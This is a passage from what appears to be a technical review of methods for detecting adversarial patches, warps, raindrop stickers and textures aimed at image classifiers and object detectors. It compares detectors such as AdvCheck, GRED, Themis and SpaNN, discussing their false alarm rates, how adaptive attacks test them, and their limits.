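Chen and colleagues then tested AdvCheck on pictures that nobody had attacked. They collected 500 ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures that VGG19 misclassified and 500 more that it misclassified because of simulated weather. AdvCheck flagged up to 97% of these errors, compared with about 70% on average for the other detectors. Chen and colleagues present this as a strength, but it also changes what the false alarm rate means, because a flagged picture that nobody attacked may still be one that the network misclassified.

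AdvCheck's reported false alarm rate for VGG19 was 0%, which can only cover clean pictures that VGG19 labels correctly. VGG19 mislabels 8.96% of clean pictures. If AdvCheck flags 97% of the mislabeled pictures and none of the others, it flags about 8.7% of all clean pictures. If one picture in 10,000 is attacked, that means about 870 alarms on clean pictures for each attacked picture. Those alarms would be useful to someone who wants to know when to distrust a label, but they would all be false alarms to someone who wants to know whether a road sign has a sticker on it.

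Chen and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, designed to change the label while keeping the local gradient close to that of the clean picture. AdvCheck still detected between 81.6% and 96.4% of the resulting pictures. However, each attack ran for only ten rounds. The detection rate on both networks was lowest when Chen and colleagues gave the most weight to matching the clean gradient, and they did not try a higher weight.

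### Detecting error and detecting tampering

*GraN* (Lust and Condurache, 2020) aims to detect errors of any kind, based on the idea that a large gradient indicates uncertainty. It blurs the picture slightly and computes a loss that is high if the classifier no longer supports its original label. It then measures the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the weights in each layer, and a simple statistical model turns those sizes into a probability of error. On CIFAR-10, the area under the ROC curve was 99.90% for one strong attack, 89.30% for untampered pictures that the network misclassified and 89.21% for errors caused by random noise. Lust and Condurache did not test patches, and a slight blur would probably have little effect on a patch made to survive printing.

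Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, also use a single detector for both natural and adversarial errors. They observed that flipping or shifting an image tends to change the classifier's output much more if the image was misclassified than if it was classified correctly.

In *Deep Detector Health Management under Adversarial Campaigns*, Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues (2019) argue that this overlap is unavoidable. A typical experiment compares ordinary pictures, which the classifier mostly gets right, with successful attacks, which it always gets wrong. A detector can therefore separate the two groups by recognising difficult pictures, without measuring anything specific to attacks. Echauz and colleagues doubt that the attacker's intent leaves any measurable trace. They warn against overriding the classifier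 whenever such a detector raises an alarm. In a simplified two-class model without attacks, doing so reduced accuracy from 93% to 79%, because the classifier had labelled many difficult cases correctly.

Their argument applies best to detectors that depend on the classifier's output. A printed pattern is present in the picture even if the intent behind it is invisible, so a detector that examines the pixels or moves the region elsewhere can find evidence of it. AdvCheck doesn't locate the suspected distortion, so a user can't tell from its alarm whether the image contains a patch or is a blurred photograph.

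*How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) examined whether gradients add anything to the classifier's own confidence when detecting pictures unlike the training data, rather than attacks. GradNorm, a leading gradient score, is the product of two simpler quantities, the size of the features entering the last layer and how far the predicted probabilities are from uniform, as its designers had already shown. In Igoe and colleagues' tests on three small datasets, the second quantity alone had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.935, compared with 0.926 for the best gradient score. AdvCheck's tests did not include a detector based only on confidence, so they can't show how much of its success depends on the gradient.

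### GRED and the decision boundary

Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting and Recovering Adversarial Examples*, explain when an attack should produce a large gradient. Their detector, GRED, uses the input gradient of the loss for the predicted label. With two classes, if the predicted class leads by $d$ before softmax, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-d})$, and the size of its gradient is proportional to

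$$\frac{1}{1+e^{d}}.$$

This factor is 0.475 for a lead of 0.1 and 0.0009 for a lead of 7. The gradient therefore tends to be large near the decision boundary, where the label changes. GRED assumes that clean pictures lie far from the boundary and that an attacker who wants the smallest possible change stops just after crossing it.

The tests support this explanation and show its limits. A version of the detector that Li and colleagues trained on the gradient alone was between 94.3% and 98.6% accurate on 20 ImageNet classes against DeepFool, CW and DDN, which look for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Against PGD, which takes repeated steps within a fixed limit, its accuracy was 50.1% for untargeted attacks and 55.0% for targeted ones, compared with about 50% for guessing. Li and colleagues attribute this to PGD's larger changes, which give its images gradients similar to those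 of clean ones. The complete GRED also has a network that examines the image itself, and it uses the output of whichever network has higher confidence. This raised accuracy against PGD to over 99%.

PGD is much easier to detect if it stops as soon as the label changes. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) describes a detector that flags any image whose gradient exceeds a fixed size. On CIFAR-10, with every attack stopped at that point, the detector caught 96% of PGD images with a false alarm rate of 6%. It caught every image from an ordinary CW attack but only 22% from a version designed to keep the gradient small. That version had to make changes more than twice as large as those of the ordinary attack.

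A patch attacker has little reason to stop at the decision boundary. Karmon and colleagues aimed for 90% confidence, and the Brown patch in the banana photograph reached 99%. If a large gradient mostly reflects low confidence, the attacker can reduce it by continuing to optimise for the wrong label, so a stronger attack would also be harder to detect. AdvCheck caught more than 96% of PGD images on every network, which is some evidence against this prediction, but Chen and colleagues do not say whether their PGD attacks stopped as soon as the label changed. Testing patches at several confidence levels would settle the question.

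### Learning from saliency maps

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*, trained a network to detect attacks from pictures and their plain gradient maps. They assume that a saliency map matches its picture when the picture is clean, but not when an attack has caused a wrong label. On ten ImageNet classes, the detector recognised 84% to 94% of attacked pictures and wrongly flagged 7% to 11% of clean ones. Its accuracy depended on the strength of the attacks used for training. For one attack, a detector trained on the largest changes was 92% accurate on changes of that size but 60% accurate on the smallest.

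Li and colleagues tested this kind of detector themselves. On ImageNet, its accuracy was above 99% against PGD but about 50% against DeepFool, CW and DDN. A detector trained on the pictures alone had almost identical results, which suggests that the maps contributed little. However, they describe the maps as coming from the network's middle layers, so their version may differ from the original.

A detector trained this way is also specific to one classifier. According to *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026), ordinary training produces noisy gradient maps, while training on adversarial examples produces sparse ones. Retraining a classifier on adversarial examples to make it more robust would therefore change its gradient maps for clean images, and the detector would need retraining too.

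Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map*, use Grad-CAM without training a detector. They overlay the heatmap on the picture, classify the result and flag the picture if the label changes. They assume that a clean picture's heatmap lies on the main object, so emphasising that area should leave the label unchanged. The table gives results for VGG16, where "zero mean" means they also subtracted the picture's average brightness. FGSM is an attack that changes every pixel in a single step.

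| Processing | Weight of the heatmap | FGSM attacks detected (%) | CW attacks detected (%) | Clean pictures flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap only | 0.1 | 18.4 | 30.4 | 5.2 |
| Heatmap only | 0.5 | 68.4 | 76.8 | 30.5 |
| Zero mean only | 0 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 6.3 |
| Heatmap and zero mean | 0.1 | 82.8 | 69.6 | 6.3 |

The brightness change accounts for most of the method's detection. Adding a faint heatmap to it made no difference against FGSM and raised detection of CW attacks by about six percentage points. On ResNet-50, the strongest heatmap without the brightness change altered the labels of 76.3% of clean pictures. The method also seems poorly suited to patches. If the heatmap lies on the patch that produced the label, emphasising that area may preserve the wrong label, just as it preserves the right one in a clean picture.

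### GradID

*GradID* (Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki, 2025) examines how a picture's gradient relates to those of other pictures. It uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of the classifier's last layer. This gradient is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in space. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to describe it. A crumpled sheet of paper, for example, sits in three-dimensional space but has an intrinsic dimension of two. Razmjoo and colleagues assume that gradients from clean pictures vary in many directions and that attacks reduce the number of directions.

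One way to estimate the dimension at a point uses the distances $T_1$ and $T_2$ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours:

$$\hat d = \frac{1}{\log(T_2/T_1)}.$$

GradID computes the average dimension of a reference set of clean gradients, then adds the new picture's gradient and computes the average again. It flags the picture if the result falls outside the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles for clean pictures. Against five attacks that alter the whole image, it detected 92.7% to 100% of attacked pictures on CIFAR-10 and 85.4% to 95.3% on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

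In these comparisons, Razmjoo and colleagues give only detection rates. Cut-offs at the 10th and 90th percentiles would by construction flag about one clean picture in five. A more basic problem is that the paper defines the loss using the true label, and the algorithm takes a label as an input. If the true class has a probability of 0.99, its entry in the last layer's gradient is multiplied by 0.01. If an attack lowers that probability to 0.01, the multiplier becomes 0.99. The gradient would then reveal the error, but a defender who knew the true label could find the error by comparing that label with the classifier's answer. Using the predicted label would remove this advantage, and the paper does not report how much of the detection rate would remain. Razmjoo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mainly non-adaptive attacks.

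### The Mimetic Detector: spread or concentration

The Mimetic Detector, which Corbino (2026) presents in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, uses the image gradient and does not involve the classifier. It computes

$$T(x) = \frac{\sum_n p_n\, g_n^2}{\sum_m x_m^2},$$

where the $g_n$ are the image gradients, the $p_n$ are fixed weights and the $x_m$ are the pixel values. Before computing the gradients, the detector extends the picture by repeating the pixels at its edge. ("Mimetic" is the name of the family of numerical methods that supplies the gradients and the weights.) In effect, $T$ is the sum of the squared image gradients divided by the sum of the squared pixel values. A picture is suspicious if $T$ exceeds a threshold set on clean pictures.

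Corbino's premise is that a clean picture has most of its gradient energy (the squared gradients) along edges, while an attack spreads energy evenly over the whole picture. In a photograph of peppers, FGSM raised $T$ to 4.1–5.0 times its clean value, and PGD to 1.9–2.2 times. A smooth change of the same maximum size left $T$ within about 1% of its clean value, so the detector responds to fine detail. The test used only this photograph, so it gives no detection rate or false alarm rate.

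Local Gradients Smoothing makes nearly the opposite assumption, since it treats a dense concentration of sharp changes as the sign of an attack. A simplified example shows how much this matters. Take a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, split into 100 windows of 10 by 10, and give each pixel one jump to its neighbour. Let the squared pixel values add up to 2,500. The clean picture has 500 edge pixels with jumps of 0.4, ten in each of 50 windows, and no jumps elsewhere. The other three pictures are:

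- the clean picture with noise that adds jumps of 0.1 at the remaining 9,500 pixels
- the clean picture with a patch that fills two of the empty windows (2% of the area) with jumps of 0.4
- a clean photograph of gravel with jumps of 0.12 everywhere

The global score, a simple version of $T$, is the sum of the squared jumps divided by 2,500. The local score is the highest average jump in any window. Suppose the global alarm goes off above 0.05 and the local alarm above 0.2.

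| Picture | Global score | Alarm? | Local score | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, with edges | 0.032 | no | 0.04 | no |
| With noise | 0.070 | yes | 0.13 | no |
| With a patch | 0.045 | no | 0.40 | yes |
| Clean gravel | 0.058 | yes | 0.12 | no |

The global score detects the noise but misses the patch, and the local score does the reverse. A global threshold low enough to detect the patch would also flag the gravel.

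The global score is meant to reflect how evenly the energy is spread, but it does not measure this. Moving all the jumps into one corner would leave the sum unchanged. If the patch filled ten empty windows instead of two, the global score would rise to 0.096 and trigger the alarm. The Mimetic Detector might therefore catch a large, sharp patch, but only because the patch adds so much detail to the whole picture.

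## SpaNN: replacing one saliency threshold with many

Many of the detectors described so far depend on a fixed cut-off, such as a mean sharpness of 0.1 in LGS or 15% of the map's maximum in SentiNet. Byrd Victorica and colleagues argue that this makes a detector brittle, because the best value depends on the pictures, the network and the attack, and an attacker who knows the value can design a patch to evade it. Their detector, SpaNN, published in June 2025, applies 20 thresholds to the same map and bases its alarm on how the map changes from one threshold to the next.

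In SpaNN, "saliency" instead means activation strength, which is how strongly the filters in the first convolutional layer respond at each place in the image. SpaNN adds up all the filters' responses in each cell of a grid, without using a gradient or class label. First-layer filters respond mainly to edges, fine patterns and colour contrasts, so the resulting map is more like an image gradient than a Grad-CAM map. A high value indicates strong local detail, which may not affect the label.

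The grid is fairly fine. If the map comes from the pooling step just after the first layer of ResNet-50, a 224 by 224 pixel image gives 56 by 56 cells, and a patch 32 pixels across covers about 8 by 8 of them. Each cell depends on only a small part of the image, so a strong response lies close to the pixels that caused it.

### Themis: one threshold and one window

Han, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, had already used first-layer activations to find patches. Their defence, Themis, works in three steps:

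1. Find the highest value in the map and mark every cell that reaches at least 75% of it.
2. Slide a window across the map, as large as the largest patch the defender expects. If more than 85% of the cells in a window are marked, treat it as a possible patch, and merge windows that overlap substantially.
3. Cover each possible patch in turn and run the classifier again. If covering one of them gives a label that differs from all the others, treat that one as the patch and return the new label.

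Han and colleagues based this on 12,000 pictures from FLIC, a collection of film frames. They clustered the 200 strongest cells in each map. About 86% of the pictures had a single cluster with a patch, while about 80% had more than three without one. Themis therefore relies on strong activations being scattered in a clean picture, much as DW relies on influential pixels being scattered.

On ImageNet, a patch reduced the share of correctly identified objects to 14.0%. Themis raised it to 85.8%, and LGS to 59.1%. Han and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that penalised first-layer activation inside the patch. At the strongest penalty, Themis was still correct in 82.1% of cases, while the attack's success rate fell to 7.9%. But this attacker tried to weaken activation across the whole patch, when evading Themis only requires that too few cells pass one particular threshold.

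### Where clean and attacked pictures overlap

To see how much the threshold matters, Byrd Victorica and colleagues took 3,334 random ImageNet photographs and made three attacked versions of each, with one, two and four patches. For every picture, they counted the cells of a ResNet-50 activation map that reached a fraction $\beta$ of the map's maximum, for values of $\beta$ from 0 to 1. They did the same with local entropy, the measure Jedi uses.

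At some thresholds, the counts for clean and attacked pictures were far apart. At others they overlapped, so a detector that used only one of those thresholds could not have told the pictures apart by counting. However, the curves across all thresholds had clearly different shapes, whatever the number of patches. Smaller samples from three other datasets showed the same pattern. As the threshold rises, the number of active cells tends to fall earlier in attacked pictures than in clean ones.

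The fall probably comes earlier because the patch raises the maximum. If a patch produces the strongest response in the image, every other cell becomes weaker relative to it and drops out at a lower threshold. SpaNN makes use of this dependence on the maximum, which is a source of error in LGS.

The curves show only the median and the middle half of each group of pictures. The other half of each group lies outside that range, so a gap between the curves does not guarantee that a threshold separates individual pictures.

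### How SpaNN works

SpaNN uses the thresholds 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95. For each one, it makes a binary map in which a cell is 1 if its activation $M_{ij}$ is high enough:

$$B_{ij} = \mathbf 1\big(M_{ij} \ge \beta \max(M)\big).$$

It then groups the active cells with DBSCAN, a standard algorithm that finds dense clusters and discards isolated points. With SpaNN's settings, a cluster grows from any active cell that has at least three active cells directly above, below or beside it. SpaNN records four statistics for each threshold:

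- the number of active cells
- the number of clusters
- the average distance between cells in the same cluster, averaged over the clusters
- the standard deviation of that distance from cluster to cluster

The result is four curves of 20 points each. SpaNN rescales each curve to run from −1 to 1 and passes all four to a small one-dimensional convolutional network, which detects patterns along the curves. The network outputs a score between 0 and 1, and SpaNN raises an alarm if the score is high enough.

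A small made-up map illustrates what the curves contain. The block of 10s is a patch, the cross of 4s is an object, and the 2s are background.

| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The clean version of the picture has 2s in place of the 10s, so its maximum is 4. A threshold of 0.25 therefore corresponds to an activation of 1 in the clean picture and 2.5 in the attacked one.

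| Picture | Threshold | Active cells | Clusters | Average distance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.25 | 32 | 1 | 3.27 | 0 |
| Clean | 0.75 | 5 | 1 | 1.37 | 0 |
| With patch | 0.25 | 14 | 2 | 1.50 | 0.13 |
| With patch | 0.75 | 9 | 1 | 1.63 | 0 |

The clean picture has more than twice as many active cells as the attacked one at a threshold of 0.25, but fewer at 0.75. A rule that flags pictures with few active cells would therefore work at the lower threshold and fail at the higher one. Over the full range of thresholds, the clean picture keeps all 32 cells up to 0.50, while the attacked one loses its background above 0.20. Rescaling removes the absolute numbers but preserves the threshold at which this drop occurs.

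An attacker could evade Themis on the same map by raising one of the nine patch cells to 20. The 75% threshold then becomes 15 and only that cell passes, so Themis finds no dense window. The other eight cells remain active at every threshold up to 0.50, so SpaNN still records a compact cluster at those thresholds. Whether it raises an alarm depends on what its network has learned. A clean picture of a small chequered flag against a grey sky could also produce a map like the one above, and no choice of thresholds would distinguish it from an attacked image.

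### One patch, two patches, four patches

Byrd Victorica and colleagues compared SpaNN with Themis, Jedi and NAPGuard, a network trained to draw boxes around patches. For ImageNet, they used ResNet-50 and made a separate set of patches for each photograph. The table gives each detector's accuracy in per cent, at its best setting, on equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures. An attack is effective if it makes the classifier give the wrong label.

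| Attack | SpaNN | Themis | Jedi | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patch, effective | 96.66 | 97.66 | 89.07 | 69.82 |
| One patch, failed | 96.35 | 59.20 | 49.81 | 69.00 |
| Two patches, effective | 96.64 | 63.90 | 82.98 | 75.84 |
| Two patches, failed | 96.64 | 58.45 | 49.95 | 75.39 |
| Four patches, effective | 97.33 | 57.79 | 80.01 | 88.70 |
| Four patches, failed | 97.65 | 62.18 | 48.85 | 88.63 |

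Themis is one percentage point better than SpaNN on effective single patches. *Saliuitl* (Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025), a follow-up by the same three researchers, adds a repair stage to SpaNN's detection method. It attributes a similar lead for Themis to its being given the patch size. Themis repaired 92.86% of effective single-patch attacks on ImageNet and *Saliuitl* repaired 88.69%, but Themis fell to 86.63% when its window was based on half the true patch size.

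With two patches, Themis does little better than chance. One reason is that its last step covers one patch but leaves the other in place, so the label may stay wrong. Another is that its window is sized for a single patch. According to the supplement to *Saliuitl* (2025), the total patch area stays the same as the number of patches increases, so each of two patches has half the area and each of four has a quarter. Each patch then fills at most half or a quarter of the window, far short of the 85% that Themis normally requires. Lowering that requirement would let in more clean regions.

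Jedi loses less accuracy because it can mask several regions at once, although it deletes small fragments and may discard some smaller patches with them. SpaNN's accuracy hardly changes, even though its network trained only on clean pictures and pictures with one patch. SpaNN doesn't need to locate or cover the patches, and the earlier drop in active cells occurs with any number of them.

With equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures, an accuracy of 96.66% means that the share of attacks missed and the share of clean pictures wrongly flagged add up to 6.68%. If the two shares are equal, the false alarm rate is 3.34%. If one picture in 10,000 is attacked, SpaNN would then raise about 350 false alarms for each attack it catches. SentiNet and TaintRadar have the same problem when attacks are rare.

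### Attacks that fail

Byrd Victorica and colleagues turned Jedi and Themis into detectors that raise an alarm when the label changes, which mostly explains the results for failed attacks. After a failed attack, the label is already right and covering the patch normally leaves it right, so the detectors raise no alarm. A detector that never raises an alarm is correct on every clean picture and wrong on every attacked one, so its accuracy is 50%.

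Jedi is slightly below this level because of its false alarms. Themis reaches 58% to 62%, so it must raise an alarm on some failed attacks. A patch that doesn't change the label may still bring the classifier close to changing it, and covering part of the object could then change the label. SpaNN and NAPGuard don't use the classifier's label, and each does about equally well on failed and effective attacks.

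A repair method succeeds when it leaves a correct label alone, so these figures don't count against Jedi or Themis as repair methods. The figures do matter to someone who wants to know that an attack is under way, because a sticker that fails from one angle may work from another. Byrd Victorica and colleagues point out that SpaNN can raise the alarm before an attack succeeds, but such an alarm also interrupts a classifier that was giving the right answer.

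How much this affects the overall result depends on how often attacks fail. On ImageNet, 89.59% of the single-patch attacks were effective. When all of them are counted, Themis's accuracy is about 93.7% and SpaNN's is 96.6%, so SpaNN overtakes Themis even with one patch. On CIFAR-10, only 50.22% of single-patch attacks were effective, and the difference is much larger.

### Do the extra thresholds help?

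Unlike Themis, SpaNN uses many thresholds, relies on a trained network instead of fixed rules, and ignores the label, so its advantage can't be credited to the thresholds alone. The cleanest test would be to train the same network on statistics from a single threshold, but Byrd Victorica and colleagues never tested fewer than four.

SpaNN achieved most of its accuracy with only four thresholds. On ImageNet pictures with one patch, overall accuracy was 93.39% with 4 thresholds, 95.84% with 10, 96.62% with 20 and 96.93% with 50. For object detection on Pascal VOC, it rose from 87.99% with 4 to 95.67% with 20, then fell to 92.66% with 50, perhaps because the network overfitted. Computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of thresholds but doesn't grow with the number of patches. Byrd Victorica and colleagues consider 10 thresholds a good compromise between accuracy and computing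 time.

The clustering seems to matter less than the thresholds. In the supplement to *Saliuitl*, a version that only counts active cells repaired 88.09% of single-patch attacks on ImageNet, compared with 88.69% for the version that uses all four statistics. It also caused 1.29% of clean images to be misclassified, instead of 0.71%. Most of the useful information therefore appears to be in how the number of active cells falls as the threshold rises, which takes much less computation than clustering.

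### The adaptive test

Byrd Victorica and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows SpaNN. The attack minimises a weighted sum of its usual loss $L$ and SpaNN's alarm score:

$$L_a = (1-\gamma)\,L + \gamma\,L_{\text{SpaNN}}.$$

A higher $\gamma$ gives more weight to avoiding detection. Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained five patches for each of seven values of $\gamma$ between 0 and 0.95. The detection rate fell at high values, but the patches' effect on the undefended model fell faster. They conclude that SpaNN is robust to such an attacker.

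This test covered only object detection, using single patches meant to hide people in the INRIA photographs. Victorica and colleagues later tested the repair method in the same setting. Each patch had to work on many people, whereas each ImageNet patch had to work on only one photograph and may be easier to hide, as with Grad-CAM. There is no comparable adaptive test of SpaNN on an image classifier.

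It is also unclear how strong the attack was. SpaNN's hard thresholds and clustering have no usable gradient, and the paper doesn't explain how the attacker got one. Without a smooth replacement, the second term would contribute no gradient, and a higher $\gamma$ would only reduce the weight of the first. Weaker patches would then not be evidence that fooling the model conflicts with avoiding detection.

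Difficult gradients can also make other patch defences look robust. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that an adaptive attack easily bypassed SAC, a defence with a trained patch-finding network, but had little effect on PAD. It attributes PAD's resistance partly to the difficulty of optimising through its large segmentation model. A stronger test of SpaNN could replace each hard threshold with a steep but smooth curve, as Li and colleagues did when they attacked TaintRadar. This would give a gradient to the number of active cells, which seems to carry most of the information.

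### What the network has learned to treat as clean

SpaNN has no hand-set saliency threshold, but whether it classifies a picture as clean depends on its training data. For ImageNet, Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained it on 2% of the validation photographs and a copy of each with a single patch added. For CIFAR-10, they used only 250 photographs and their patched copies. They trained a separate network for each dataset, and they call the need to retrain SpaNN for a new setting its "main limitation".

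The paper's curves show why retraining may be necessary. The curve of active cell counts for clean INRIA pictures was closer to the curves for attacked pictures, from either INRIA or CIFAR-10, than to the curve for clean CIFAR-10 pictures. A network trained on CIFAR-10 might therefore flag many clean INRIA pictures. The two datasets also had different victim models, which may matter more than the pictures, since INRIA and Pascal VOC shared a model and had similar curves. Changing the camera may thus cause fewer problems than changing the model, but nobody has measured SpaNN's false alarm rate after either change.

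NAPGuard, a trained detector, can perform much worse on new data. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports that its average precision at finding patches was 99.46% on INRIA but between 42.92% and 58.15% on four collections of driving scenes. The objects in those scenes were often small, so a change of camera doesn't fully explain the drop. NAPGuard also works differently from SpaNN, so the size of its drop can't be used to estimate SpaNN's.

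Unfamiliar patches are a separate difficulty. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) describes trained detectors that identify familiar patches perfectly, and warns that such results can give "a false sense of security" about unfamiliar ones. In the object detection tests, SpaNN was trained on one patch design, and its accuracy on single patches of that design was 97.57% on INRIA and 95.67% on Pascal VOC. On an unfamiliar, more natural-looking patch, its accuracy fell moderately, to between 90% and 92% on INRIA and about 85% to 86% on Pascal VOC, but was still higher than that of the other detectors. SpaNN also did better than NAPGuard on two further sets of unfamiliar patches, but these contained only 22 and 16 clean pictures. In the smaller set, one false alarm changes the false alarm rate by more than six percentage points.

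All of these patches were conspicuous. *IAP* (2025) describes nearly invisible patches that evaded six defences, including Jedi, Jujutsu and DW. *Adversarial Patch EXterminator* criticises existing defences for doing poorly on patches that are tiny, irregular or blend into the background. A faint patch might not produce the strongest activation in the picture, so the rest of the map would not drop out early. Shape can matter too. When Victorica and colleagues replaced square patches with triangular ones on ImageNet, their repair rate fell from 88.69% to 50.65%, though some of that loss may come from the repair stage.

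SpaNN can also train without attacked pictures, by learning to separate the curves of clean pictures from random numbers. It then no longer depends on a particular patch design, though it still depends on the collection of clean pictures used. On single patches, accuracy fell only from 96.62% to 93.78% on ImageNet, but from 95.67% to 84.17% on Pascal VOC.

No independent replication of SpaNN appears to have been published, and *Saliuitl* seems to be the only later work that builds on it. Before using SpaNN with a new camera, a defender can at least estimate its false alarm rate by running it on several thousand clean pictures from that camera and counting the alarms.

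## Warps, raindrops, textures and noisy clean images

SpaNN and most of the earlier detectors look for a compact block that is sharper or more influential than the rest of the image. But an attacker can also warp an image slightly, blur parts of it or spread a pattern over a whole garment, and these changes need not produce such a block. Clean images often contain one, such as a printed logo on a plain shirt.

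### Warps

Two attacks from 2018 move pixels instead of repainting them. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, presented stAdv, and Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, presented a similar method. Both give every point $u$ of the picture a small displacement $\tau(u)$, which determines where the new picture takes its colour from:

$$x'(u) = x(u + \tau(u)).$$

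A warp isn't strictly a local distortion, because it can extend over the whole picture, but it shows how an attack can work without adding a new pattern. The warping attack ADef changed Inception v3's label for 98.94% of the ImageNet photographs it had classified correctly. The largest displacement in a photograph averaged only 0.60 pixels. Xiao and colleagues asked people whether a warped picture or its original looked more realistic, and people chose the warped one 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

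Such a warp may hardly affect the image gradient. Along a single row, the slope of the warped picture at $u$ is the slope of the original at $u + \tau(u)$, multiplied by $1 + d\tau/du$. If the displacement changes by 0.05 pixels from one pixel to the next, the slope changes by only 5%, so the warp moves edges without making them much sharper.

If a row of pixels with the values 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 is shifted by half a pixel, the second pixel lands halfway up the edge and becomes 0.5. That change of 0.3 is almost ten times the usual limit of 8/255 for faint noise. But the row is now smoother, because the single jump of 0.6 has become two jumps of 0.3, so LGS would find no new sharp region to darken. Jedi would probably miss the warp too, since most of the pixel values are still there. This is an inference, because neither paper measured the image gradient. It holds less well where the displacement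 varies quickly, which can happen with ADef because its standard setting smooths the displacements over only a pixel or so.

Warps also tend to be strongest where the clean image already has sharp edges. In ADef, the displacement at a pixel depends on the product of the image gradient and the input gradient, so it is large mainly on edges the classifier is sensitive to. Xiao and colleagues also saw the largest displacements near edges.

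They also used Class Activation Mapping, the method from which Grad-CAM developed, to see which parts of an image the network responded to. For a photograph of a bicycle, Inception v3's map highlighted the bicycle. They then warped copies of the photograph so that the network labelled them as a goldfish, a dog and a cat. People could barely tell the copies from the original, but the maps highlighted completely different regions, which varied with the label. For a mountain bike with the same three target labels, nearly 90% of the displacements fell on the bike. If the highlighted regions lay off the bike, a detector that masks or tests the most salient region would be examining pixels that the attack had barely moved.

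In another example, the network labelled a cinema as a "missile", and the map narrowed from the whole building and its tower to the tower alone. Two attacks that add faint noise had the same effect. A map that highlights a tower for "missile" looks reasonable, so its shape gives no sign of an attack. Xiao and colleagues give only individual examples, with no figures for how often warps move the map.

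Simple smoothing doesn't reliably undo a warp either. Averaging each pixel with its neighbours in a 3 by 3 square restored accuracy on warped CIFAR-10 pictures to between 45% and 50%. An attack that accounted for the averaging succeeded nearly every time.

### Raindrops

*AdvRain* (Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique, 2023) simulated a transparent sticker on a camera lens, printed with marks that look like raindrops. Each drop blurs and slightly bends the part of the picture behind it. Twenty drops, each 10 pixels in radius, lowered VGG-19's accuracy on ImageNet pictures from 100% to 59%, and 40 drops lowered it to 39%. The paper's abstract reports a somewhat larger fall for 20 drops than the table these figures come from. Larger drops did more damage, with 20 drops of 15 pixels in radius lowering accuracy to 37%.

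In one illustration, raindrops in random positions, meant to represent natural rain, left accuracy at 97%, while drops in carefully chosen positions reduced it to 40%. A detector that flags the drops themselves would therefore also flag harmless natural rain.

Guesmi and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps for an ordinary patch and for AdvRain. The patch drew the map away from the object and onto itself. The raindrops instead made the network overlook important features of the object, without creating a new bright region. The comparison consists of a few illustrations, so it can't show how often this happens.

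The saliency-based detectors share the assumption that an attacker adds evidence for the wrong label, but raindrops can work by removing evidence for the right one. A saliency map shows what supports the current label, so it can't highlight a feature that a drop has blurred away. DW would then mask whatever part of the object was still influential, which could make the damage worse. SentiNet would paste that part into other pictures, where it would probably behave like any clean region. Nobody appears to have tested either detector on AdvRain.

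*AdvRain* calls the ordinary patch in this comparison a low-frequency pattern and the raindrops a high-frequency one, but the two labels have almost certainly been swapped. The paper's introduction correctly describes the drops as blurry dots that lack the high-frequency patterns of most attacks. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, so a row that alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 ends up close to 0.5 throughout. The labels as printed would also contradict LGS, which relies on patches having rapid changes from pixel to pixel. With the labels corrected, the passage is no evidence against LGS.

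### Textures that cover a whole garment

*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* measures frequencies directly, at six scales from fine to coarse. On average, five adversarial patches had much stronger detail than clean crops at the five finest scales, and about the same at the coarsest. Ordinary patches are therefore strong in both high and lower frequencies. There were only 16 clean crops, all from one collection of photographs of people, which is too few to represent foliage, text and other subjects.

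The paper is mainly about textures, which cover an entire piece of clothing so that a network fails to detect the person wearing it. One texture, AdvTexture, from *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022), is a repeating pattern designed to work even when the camera sees only part of it. Another, AdvCaT, uses four camouflage colours. According to the 2026 paper, researchers had tested earlier defences against physical attacks, including LGS and Jedi, only on patches.

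Its own defence, Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), compares neighbouring pixels, then neighbouring blocks of two by two pixels, then blocks of four by four. Roughly, it blurs an area if the average brightness of neighbouring blocks differs by more than 0.17 at any of these scales. If a fabric has soft stripes that brighten by 0.05 per pixel for eight pixels and then darken again, neighbouring pixels differ by 0.05, blocks of two by 0.10 and blocks of four by 0.20, so only the last difference exceeds 0.17. LGS compares only neighbouring pixels. If the sharpest jump in the picture is 1, the stripes have $g = 0.05$ and stay under its threshold. ASD would also blur a softly lit curtain, which could have the same stripes.

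The table gives average precision for detecting people, on a scale from 0 to 100. The clean column covers pictures without an attack. In the next three columns, the attacker optimised against each defence. The last two cover video of people wearing printed clothes that were designed without regard to any defence.

| Defence | Clean | Patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT | AdvTexture, filmed | AdvCaT, filmed |
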